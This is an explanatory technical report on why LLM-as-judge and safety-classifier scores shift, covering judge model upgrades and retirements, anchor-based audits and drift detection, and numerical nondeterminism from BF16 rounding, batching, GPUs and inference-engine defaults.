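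Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. Google may handle some retired models differently. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that collects companies' announcements, lists "automatic routing" for Gemini 2.5 models in a Google notice of 1 December 2026. If this means a newer model will answer requests for the old one, an evaluator's scores may shift without any error.

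### Five upgrades on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how large such shifts can be. Twelve models on Bedrock each scored the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times on the official 0-to-1,000 scale. Including a second set of essays, in English, and various checks, the study made 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

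Sunkavalli treats the models like human examiners, who can rank essays in the same order and still differ in how harshly they mark. Severity is a model's average score minus the average human score, so −100 means the model marks 100 points lower than people on average. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Upgrade | Severity before | Severity after | Shift | Correlation with human scores |
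|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

(Some shifts differ by a point from the gap between the two severities because of rounding.)

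If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, its average would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. The correlation with human scores would rise slightly. Subtracting 133 from every score doesn't change the correlation, so an evaluator who chose graders by correlation alone would miss the drop and see a small improvement.

Sunkavalli tested whether chance could explain the shifts by randomly swapping the "old" and "new" labels on the essays' scores many times and recording the largest shift among the five pairs each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99 percent of these recorded shifts.

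Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. Agreement was measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so it is partly sensitive to severity. The prediction failed, as agreement clearly changed in four of the five upgrades. For Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.36 to 0.25. An evaluator who tracks kappa would probably notice a change of that size, but could not tell from kappa alone whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient.

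The human scores came from essay-correction websites, which released one score per essay and no information about the markers. The fact that Nova 2 Lite's scores are closer to them is therefore weak evidence that it marks better than Nova Lite. The score shifts between versions do not depend on the human scores, since both versions marked the same essays.

Sunkavalli lost access to one of the judges, Sonnet 4, during the study. To detect changes in a model whose name stayed the same, the study had every model score 12 extra essays at temperature zero at the start, at a day boundary and at the end. Between the Portuguese and English parts, Sonnet 4 failed on all 12 because its provider had restricted it as "legacy" and the platform refused the requests, so it has no English results. This shows that a proprietary judge can become unavailable mid-project, but any ordinary request would have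 revealed the loss, so it is little evidence that the extra essays can catch a silent change in behaviour. The method will also need adapting for models that no longer accept a temperature setting, for example by averaging several runs per essay.

Sunkavalli also tested two remedies. Comparing the old and new versions' scores on 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point Opus shift would take about 100 essays. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95 percent of simulated deployments. But because calibration mainly corrects a judge's average score, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 to 160 points across all the judges.

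### Origin, order and resolution

Because all 12 models ran on one company's servers, Sunkavalli could not separate the effect of new weights from that of new hosting software. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided the problem by running open-weight judges from files identified by their revision hashes. They had three older judges and their successors score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They describe what a judge does with this equation:

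s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here x is a proposal and v is the judge's version. The judge's assessments of x on criteria such as soundness and novelty make up z(x). The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts (they are not the model's weights), b_v is a constant, and g_v converts the total into the score the judge prints.

Suppose proposal A rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B rates 5 and 8. The old judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3, has a constant of zero and prints the total as it is. A new judge could differ in any of the three parts:

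| Judge | Score for A | Score for B | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6.8 | 5.9 | |
| New, with the constant at −1 (origin change) | 5.8 | 4.9 | Recalibrate |
| New, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 (order change) | 5.6 | 6.8 | Rescore everything with one version |
| New, with g almost flat (resolution change) | 6 | 6 | Reject the new judge |

After an origin change, adding 1 to each new score restores the old scale. No such formula can repair an order change, because two proposals with the same old score can now have different new scores. After a resolution change, the scores can no longer be used to tell A from B. Nobody can observe z(x) directly, so Zhang and Yang infer the type of change from patterns in the scores.

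Each of their three upgrades mainly showed a different type. The average shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores. Turnover is the share of proposals in the old judge's top 30 percent that are not in the new judge's top 30 percent.

| Upgrade | Average shift | Turnover in the top 30% | Tied pairs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B → 3.6 27B | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% | Mostly origin |
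| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 26% | Order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% | Resolution |

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, but nothing else about its output looked wrong. The software could read every score, and the written justifications were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, the model listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average); its predecessor did not do this. An evaluator who spot-checked the explanations would probably have approved the upgrade.

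The failure also depended on the prompt. When Zhang and Yang reworded the rubric without changing its meaning, the spread of the new judge's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old judge's 0.94. On code-review tasks, the new judge easily separated good code from bad.

The 59 percent turnover is less reliable than the 93 percent. Zhang and Yang sampled the judges' output at a temperature of 0.6, and when they reran the old Mistral judge, 38 percent of its top group changed. The new judge also produces so many ties that membership of the top group depends heavily on how the software breaks them. In a second analysis of the three upgrades, turnover ranged from 34 to 52 percent, and the figures for Mistral imply that its turnover was at the bottom of that range. Turnover between versions still exceeded the average turnover from rerunning each version, by about 12 percentage points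 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Gemma is the best example of an average that hides large changes in scores. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, so the differences nearly cancelled in the average. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as the clearest sign that the ranking changed, but a judge that merely used more of the scale could produce the same pattern. The 35 points of extra turnover are better evidence, because using more of the scale would not change the ranking.

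Zhang and Yang tested whether differences in subject knowledge explained the gap between older and newer judges. They gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical lists of facts about each proposal, and the gap barely changed. The lists deliberately left out the proposals' flaws, so the test does not show what effect expert notes would have had.

Newer judges were not consistently stricter in these results, although some teams assume they will be when planning for upgrades. Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, while three of Sunkavalli's five upgrades made the judge stricter. Successive upgrades in one family can also shift scores in different directions, as Claude Sonnet's did.

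### Does the new judge grade better?

A shift in scores might be worth accepting if the new judge were more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models as judges on four datasets of human judgments. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to its 4-billion-parameter version brought a reliable gain. That step raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons.

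None of the nine tests between adjacent MiniMax releases found a significant difference, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, though tests of this size could have missed a real gain of a point or two. Even judges with similar accuracy can give different verdicts. If two judges are each right on 80 percent of comparisons but make their mistakes on different items, they can disagree on up to 40 percent of them. An evaluator who has to move from one release to the next may therefore lose comparability with past results without gaining accuracy.

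Other upgrades do help. Of the six open judges in Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 tracked human reviewers' soundness scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Switching to it also changed the ranking most, relative to ordinary rerun noise. Gemma 4 is probably a better choice than Gemma 3 for a new project on this task, but an evaluator halfway through a comparison with Gemma 3 has good reason to finish with it.

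### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge before it scores anything important. Their anchor set has 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 were chosen without regard to quality. The old and new versions of the judge each score the set several times, which takes about 200 calls in total. The evaluator then asks three questions in order.

1. Has the judge stopped discriminating? If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the sound and flawed ones are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the evaluator should not use the new judge.
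2. Has the ranking changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a rerun, the evaluator should rescore the old material with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has only the level moved? If the versions disagree about which side of the pass mark more than 10 percent of items fall on, the evaluator should recalibrate using the anchors.

The check for repeated scores matters because the gap between sound and flawed anchors flagged the broken Mistral judge in only about half of the random resamples of the anchor set.

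Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the fairest test is on models that played no part in setting them. They tried two such pairs of proprietary or hosted judges, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's v4-flash with v4-pro. In both cases the audit found that the judge worked but needed recalibration. The diagnosis held when they scored 220 more proposals with the GPT pair, but the problem was larger than the anchors had indicated. The two versions disagreed on pass or fail for 12.5 percent of the anchors and 33 percent of the larger set, and recalibration reduced the second figure to 19 percent. Zhang and Yang note that a pinned snapshot does not guarantee frozen weights, so the result applies to those snapshots as OpenAI served them at the time.

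The second question seems too strict as written. For Qwen and for the GPT pair, the versions also agreed with each other slightly less than either agreed with itself. The rule would therefore require rescoring in both cases, although Zhang and Yang recommend recalibration. An evaluator who adopts the audit needs to decide how large a drop in agreement warrants rescoring.

The first question is easy to apply to a safety classifier. If a new version labels nearly every answer "safe", the error will show up on a few dozen anchors that people have labelled harmful. Without those anchors, the falling harmful rate would look as if the chatbot had improved.

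### Has the chatbot changed, or the judge?

An audit helps an evaluator who knows that the judge is about to change, but someone who continuously monitors a chatbot with a proprietary judge may not know about the change. If the average score drops, either the chatbot got worse or the judge's scoring became stricter, and the right response is different in each case.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell whether the judge has changed. The evaluator sets aside anchors with human scores before monitoring begins and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The chatbot cannot affect the anchors because their text never changes, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge must have changed.

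The hard part is deciding when the gap has moved too far to be due to chance. A common approach is to run an ordinary significance test on recent results each time a new one arrives. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and over hundreds of tests those chances add up. In Li's simulations, this approach raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li instead treats the evidence as a running bet against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

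e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

where g is the current gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q₀ is the average gap before monitoring, and λ is the size of the bet, set using only earlier results. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a mirror image bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, e averages 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake will ever reach 1/α to at most α, however often the evaluator looks.

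Suppose the judge at first matches the human scores on average, so q₀ is 0.5, and then starts scoring 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, so g is 0.4. Li's threshold on one dataset was 100, which allows for five rubrics, two directions and a 10 percent overall chance of a false alarm. With λ at 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake would pass 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 items if the judge rescores an anchor after every fifth item.

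The method places a second bet of the same kind on the chatbot's scores. If only this bet raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the chatbot. If the bet on the anchors raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the chatbot alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the chatbot's scores untrustworthy.

Li tested the method on streams built from two existing datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, after a median of about 500 items. It never attributed the change to the chatbot, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the chatbot's alarm responds only to falling scores. In a harder test, Li kept the same judge model but instructed it to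 grade more strictly. Using a window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries.

These results required 200 human-scored anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every twentieth item, the method detected the change of Gemini model in only 4 of 60 runs. In a separate test with an artificially harsher judge, the method used the same reduced settings and wrongly attributed the change in scores to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

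### The same upgrade with stored weights

An evaluator who runs a judge from stored files can answer Li's question more easily. If the revision hash, prompt and software are the same in March as in February, the judge has not changed, though small arithmetic differences can arise between runs. A lower average in March must then come mainly from changes in the material being graded.

Open judges are no steadier than proprietary ones when upgraded, as the collapse of Mistral-Small 3.2 shows, but their holders can choose when to upgrade and can reverse the change. Someone with the weights for both versions can run the old and new judges side by side for a year, rescore an archive with either, and go back if the new one fails an audit. An Anthropic customer may have as little as 60 days after a retirement notice to do the same work. If a problem appears after the old model is retired, the customer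 can recalibrate or find another judge, but cannot return to the old one.

The evaluator has this advantage only after saving the files. A script that downloads a judge by name each time it runs may fetch the developer's latest version, which recreates the alias problem with open weights. Evaluators who rent an open-weight model also can't choose when to switch versions. The two Llama models in Sunkavalli's study were open-weight, but they ran on Amazon's servers, where Amazon set the schedule.

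Reverting to an earlier judge also brings back that judge's flaws. Restoring Mistral-Small 3.1 would give a usable spread of scores again, but when Zhang and Yang ran it a second time, more than a third of its top proposals were different.

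## Why the same weights can give different scores

Random sampling explains part of the difference between Zhang and Yang's two runs of Mistral-Small 3.1. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding). Even then, the same weights and prompt often give different scores, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the hardware and software that run the model.

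### Three numbers, two sums

Most open-weight models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps two or three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds anything in between up or down. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example:

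| Order of addition | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 |

In the first order, the two small numbers are together just large enough to raise the total to the next value the format can represent. In the second, each is added separately and lost to rounding. Floating-point addition, which computers use for such numbers, is therefore non-associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits and gives the same answer in both orders here, but with other numbers its results can also differ in the last digit.

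A model computes each logit through a very large number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, splits the work among its cores, and the split determines the order in which the terms are added.

Batch size can change how each sum is divided among GPU cores. With a large batch of requests, each core has enough work computing whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies variation in batch size as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns identical bits every time, which contradicts many engineers' earlier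 explanation that the variation came from cores finishing in an unpredictable order. On a busy server, batch size varies with the number of other people's requests, which a customer can neither see nor control.

The type of GPU matters because software libraries choose a different kernel (a small program for one operation) for each chip. The matrix units inside NVIDIA's GPUs also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings, run on three GPU types, chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 typical matrix shapes. The number of GPUs matters too, because an engine that spreads a model over four GPUs has to add up four partial results, instead of the two it would have with two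 GPUs.

### From a rounding error to a changed verdict

BF16 numbers get further apart as they get larger. Between 16 and 32, a common range for the logits of likely tokens, they are 0.125 apart. Suppose a grader's logits are 17.125 for "unsafe" and 17 for "safe", so it writes "unsafe". If adding the same numbers in a different order lowers the "unsafe" logit by 0.125, the two logits tie, and a drop of 0.25 makes the grader write "safe".

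Ties are a real possibility on such a coarse grid, and engines break them differently. Some select the tied token that comes first in the model's vocabulary, and at least one selects whichever tied token its parallel search happens to return.

The same grid limits classifiers that use a probability threshold. If both logits are in this range, the gap between "Yes" and "No" can be 0.375 or 0.5 but nothing in between, which gives a probability of 0.593 or 0.622. A single rounding step can then move a text across a threshold of 0.60.

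Steps of this size occur in practice. When Cooper and colleagues moved models from one GPU type to another, the gap between the two leading tokens typically changed by about 0.06. Where the chosen token flipped, the median gap had been 0.125, which is exactly one step for values between 16 and 32.

In a longer text, one different token can change everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A similarly small difference in a judge's feedback could change the score.

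### One model on twelve setups

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on every combination of GPU type (two were tested), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve setups, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

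| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the first figure as up to 9 percent variation in accuracy. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

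The individual answers were much less stable than the accuracy. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of this model's BF16 answers differed somewhere in the text between setups, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent.

Running everything in FP32 would remove most of the problem, but it would roughly double memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before the GPU uses them, so all the arithmetic happens in FP32. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between setups when using it.

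Cooper and colleagues later tested LayerCast on three GPU types and found differences in at most 0.51 percent of problems, compared with 31 to 100 percent in ordinary BF16. LayerCast makes rounding errors too small to matter in nearly every case, but it doesn't keep the order of addition constant. No level of precision rules out flips completely, because the share of tokens close enough to flip shrinks only in proportion to the error, so errors ten times smaller still leave about a tenth as many flips.

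### Five engines and a reference

Yuan and colleagues used one engine, vLLM, throughout. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) instead kept the hardware fixed and varied the engine, comparing vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. Five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Every engine used the same 16-bit weights, so the comparison excludes the further changes that low-bit copies introduce. Each model ran on a single H100 GPU with greedy decoding and one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. Pape and colleagues also prepared each prompt outside the engine and averaged the results over twelve random seeds.

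Changing only the engine shifted some scores by several points. The largest spread was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table also shows the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions.

| Engine | GSM8K (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 33.3 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 33.8 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 31.3 |
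| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 31.8 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 35.9 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 27.3 |
| Highest minus lowest | 16.6 | 8.6 |

Four of the six engines score within 0.3 points of each other on GSM8K, so nearly all of the 16.6-point spread comes from Ollama and LMDeploy. LMDeploy has the second-lowest score on GSM8K but the highest on GPQA, and no engine is best across all the models and benchmarks.

Ollama's final answer differed from the reference on 27.37 percent of the GSM8K problems (about 360), but its accuracy was only 16.6 points lower. Accuracy fell by less because some of the changes turned a wrong answer into a right one or replaced one wrong answer with another. Other models varied far less. Qwen3 30B's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 0.09 points across all six programs, though on GPQA it varied by 5.3 points.

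Most of the engines gave the same accuracy with all twelve seeds, but their scores were not reproducible on another engine. An evaluator who checks a score by rerunning the test on the same machine would get the same number and miss this problem.

### Defaults that anyone can correct, and drift that nobody can

Pape and colleagues then changed the engines' settings one by one to find the causes. Hidden defaults had the largest effects.

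Many models expect a special start token at the beginning of the prompt. Ollama added one even though the prepared prompt already had it and the researchers had instructed Ollama not to change the prompt. LMDeploy also added an extra start token for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised that model's GSM8K accuracy by 7.35 points on Ollama and by 4.70 points on LMDeploy, and the 4.70 points account for almost all of LMDeploy's shortfall. Removing it on Ollama also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 8.34 points.

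Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Switching it off, by setting it to 1.0, raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K accuracy by 11.67 points. Long mathematical reasoning has to repeat numbers and variable names, so the penalty probably pushed the model away from correct steps. The gains from the two corrections add up to more than the gap between Ollama and the reference, so they must partly overlap.

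A repetition penalty could affect a judge more directly. If a token has already appeared and its logit is positive, the usual version divides that logit by the penalty. Suppose a judge's reasoning has used "unsafe" but not "safe", and the logits for the verdict are 16 for "unsafe" and 15 for "safe". A penalty of 1.1 lowers the 16 to about 14.5, which reverses the verdict.

Prompt templates can also have hidden defaults. Llama 3.2's template normally inserts a date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' test runs continued past midnight, the changed date alone caused up to 37.6 percent of outputs to differ between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. They held the date constant for their reported results. Evaluators who use such a model as a judge should do the same, or the prompt will change every day.

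After correcting the defaults, Pape and colleagues still found numerical differences between engines. One source was prefix caching, in which an engine saves the results it computed for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. This splits the prompt into pieces and changes the order in which numbers are added. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA accuracy by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points on llama.cpp. Grading prompts are especially likely to trigger prefix caching because they usually begin with the same instructions and rubric.

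Changing how LMDeploy breaks ties lowered the same GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. Such score changes had no consistent direction, and Pape and colleagues could not trace them to a single layer of the model. Small errors built up from layer to layer. Removing these errors completely would mean giving up the optimisations that make the engines fast.

On a different GPU, the L40, scores differed by up to 17.2 points between engines, close to the 16.6 on the H100. This suggests that the differences come mainly from the software. They also persisted with batches of four requests and at a temperature of 0.7.

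In one of the additional tests, which used a set of harmful requests called JailbreakBench, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. An evaluator who reports an open-weight chatbot's rate of harmful responses should therefore record the engine that ran the chatbot as well as the one that ran the grader.

Few researchers give readers enough information to do this. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Three-quarters of these linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that did not, only 36 percent named the engine. Among 6,098 linked GitHub repositories, 63 percent included a file listing the required software, though such files do not always specify versions.

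Keeping an old engine running can also be difficult. Of the 121 self-hosted engines that Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026, 43 had received no updates to their main code for six months. An evaluator who stores a judge's weights should therefore save a copy of the engine too.

### Do judges' verdicts change as well?

The models in these experiments were answering questions rather than grading another model's work, and there is less direct evidence about judges. A judge reads a long prompt and often writes only a short verdict, so we can't use Pape and colleagues' 16.6 points to estimate how much a judge's scores would move.

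The clearest case is in *Aynaz* (Islam, 2026), which presents a desktop program that uses a small local model to explain words in technical documents. A larger open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged 131 of the explanations. Islam ran the evaluation twice on the same day, moving the model servers from two GPUs to one between runs. The explanations were byte-for-byte identical, but 24 of the 131 verdicts changed.

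Most of the changes were small. Seventeen scores moved by one point on a five-point scale, and in two borderline cases the judge reversed its verdict on whether the explanation gave the right sense of the word. The program's reported accuracy was 98.9 percent with one setup and 97.8 percent with the other. When the setup stayed the same, three runs gave identical verdicts on all 120 cases they shared. Islam's judge was therefore repeatable but not fully reproducible, like most of the engines in Pape and colleagues' tests. These results come from one judge and one change of hardware, so the 18 percent figure may not apply elsewhere.

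Given this result, Islam sensibly treated any difference of two or three cases between configurations as the judge's own variation. When a revised prompt for the program appeared to improve accuracy by two cases, Islam did not count this as a gain.

Proprietary judges' verdicts vary even when the customer changes nothing. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of these judges on Google's cloud platform ten times each at temperature zero, and the reported model version stayed the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts between runs on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to 9.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5 percent. Ayyagari suspects batching and differences between the platform's machines but could not isolate the cause, and an outside customer has few ways to do so.

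Open judges on shared GPUs have the same problem. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper about a model that writes weather reports, used Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS as judges. Because of batching, a judge could give the same report different labels on repeated passes at temperature zero. The researchers had each judge score everything three times and reported the mean.

Nobody seems to have run one open judge on several engines, as Pape and colleagues did for question answering. Until someone does, evaluators who change engines should assume their judge may have changed and should rescore an anchor set.

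### One word or a thousand

The length of a judge's output strongly affects how often it changes. Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance that an output differs between two GPUs as

1 − (1 − p)^L

where p is the chance that any one token flips and L is the number of tokens. In their data, about 1 percent of tokens had a gap of less than 0.1 between the two leading logits. A typical BF16 shift of 0.06 would threaten about 0.6 percent of tokens, and half of those shifts would widen the gap instead of closing it, so p is roughly 0.3 percent.

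| Output | Tokens | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| One-word label | 1 | 0.3% |
| Paragraph of feedback | 100 | 26% |
| Chain of thought | 1,000 | 95% |

The formula somewhat overestimates the changes, typically predicting 1.5 times the rates that Cooper and colleagues measured. It also counts every change of wording, though most don't affect the verdict. A judge can write "The answer omits the dose" on one machine and "The answer leaves out the dose" on another and still give both a 3. But the ranking of the three outputs is reliable, and it puts classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma ahead of judges that write feedback or reason at length. A one-word classifier may read a very long text, but reading doesn't produce any tokens that could change the rest of the computation.

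The 0.3 percent is an average over ordinary tokens, most of which have gaps of 4 or more. If an evaluator selects borderline texts, the flip rate will be higher, and a few repeated runs on those texts will measure it better than the formula.

### How averages hide changed verdicts

Suppose the grader labels 40 of the 1,000 chatbot answers in the example "unsafe" in half of its runs, each independently of the others. About 20 labels will differ between any two runs. But some change from "safe" to "unsafe" and others change the opposite way, so the harmful rate changes by only about 0.4 percentage points on average.

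Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) observed this on a large scale with *ListQA*, a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as all the songs nominated for a prize in certain years. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b judges each item on the list. They had it rescore the answers of three Claude models five times each.

| Model tested | Lowest average score | Highest average score | Questions with the same score in all five runs |
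|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3465 | 0.3473 | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2794 | 0.2811 | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2526 | 0.2536 | 89.9% |

The average never varied by more than 0.0017, although for Claude Opus 4.6 more than 1,200 questions received different scores in different runs. A very steady average can therefore hide changes in individual verdicts. The judge ran at a temperature of 0.7, so much of this variation must be ordinary random sampling, and the figures do not show how much came from rounding. Each question has several list items, and a change in the verdict on any one of them can change the question's score, so the share of individual verdicts that changed was probably lower than the share of questions whose scores changed.

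*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found a similar pattern without sampling. Yorke used a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. When Yorke repeated a setup unchanged, the overall scores were similar, but many individual verdicts differed.

Whether this variation matters depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts. Someone who wants to know whether one chatbot is clearly safer than another can rely on the average. Rankings are less reliable if the judge is inconsistent and the candidates are close. When Ayyagari reran Gemini 2.5 Pro, it always put the same models in its top group, whereas the Sonnet judges' top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Each verdict matters to someone deciding which answers to publish or train a model on, and to a developer whose chatbot is close to the threshold for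 AILuminate's top grade.

Changes in verdicts cancel out in the average only if they go in both directions about equally. An extra start token or a repetition penalty may push most verdicts the same way, in which case a larger test set will make the average more precise but won't correct the bias.

### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch, a property called batch invariance. In a language model, only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it) need the new kernels, because only they add up long lists of numbers.

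For matrix multiplication, the software uses the same procedure for every batch size instead of choosing the fastest, which makes the operation about 20 percent slower. Attention is harder because the list of earlier tokens keeps growing. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 when that suits the number of free cores, and into different blocks when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel always uses a block size of 256, which gives three full blocks and one of 232.

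With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3 8B, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than ordinary vLLM.

The two engines that evaluators are most likely to use for large jobs now both offer such a mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's version, which users turn on with a single option when starting the server. In the developers' tests, the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Outputs took 34 percent longer on average with the two faster of the three attention methods tested. The tests used outputs of at least 1,024 tokens, so the slowdown may be different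 for a classifier that outputs one word.

When SGLang's mode was introduced in September 2025, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists some mixture-of-experts models as tested, including both sizes of gpt-oss. The gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers are based on gpt-oss, so they will probably work too. The list also includes Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and many Qwen models, but no Gemma model, so anyone who runs ShieldGemma this way would have to test it first. vLLM's mode is still in beta and requires an NVIDIA GPU from the A100's generation or later. *Batch Invariance* also warns of lower speed but gives no figure.

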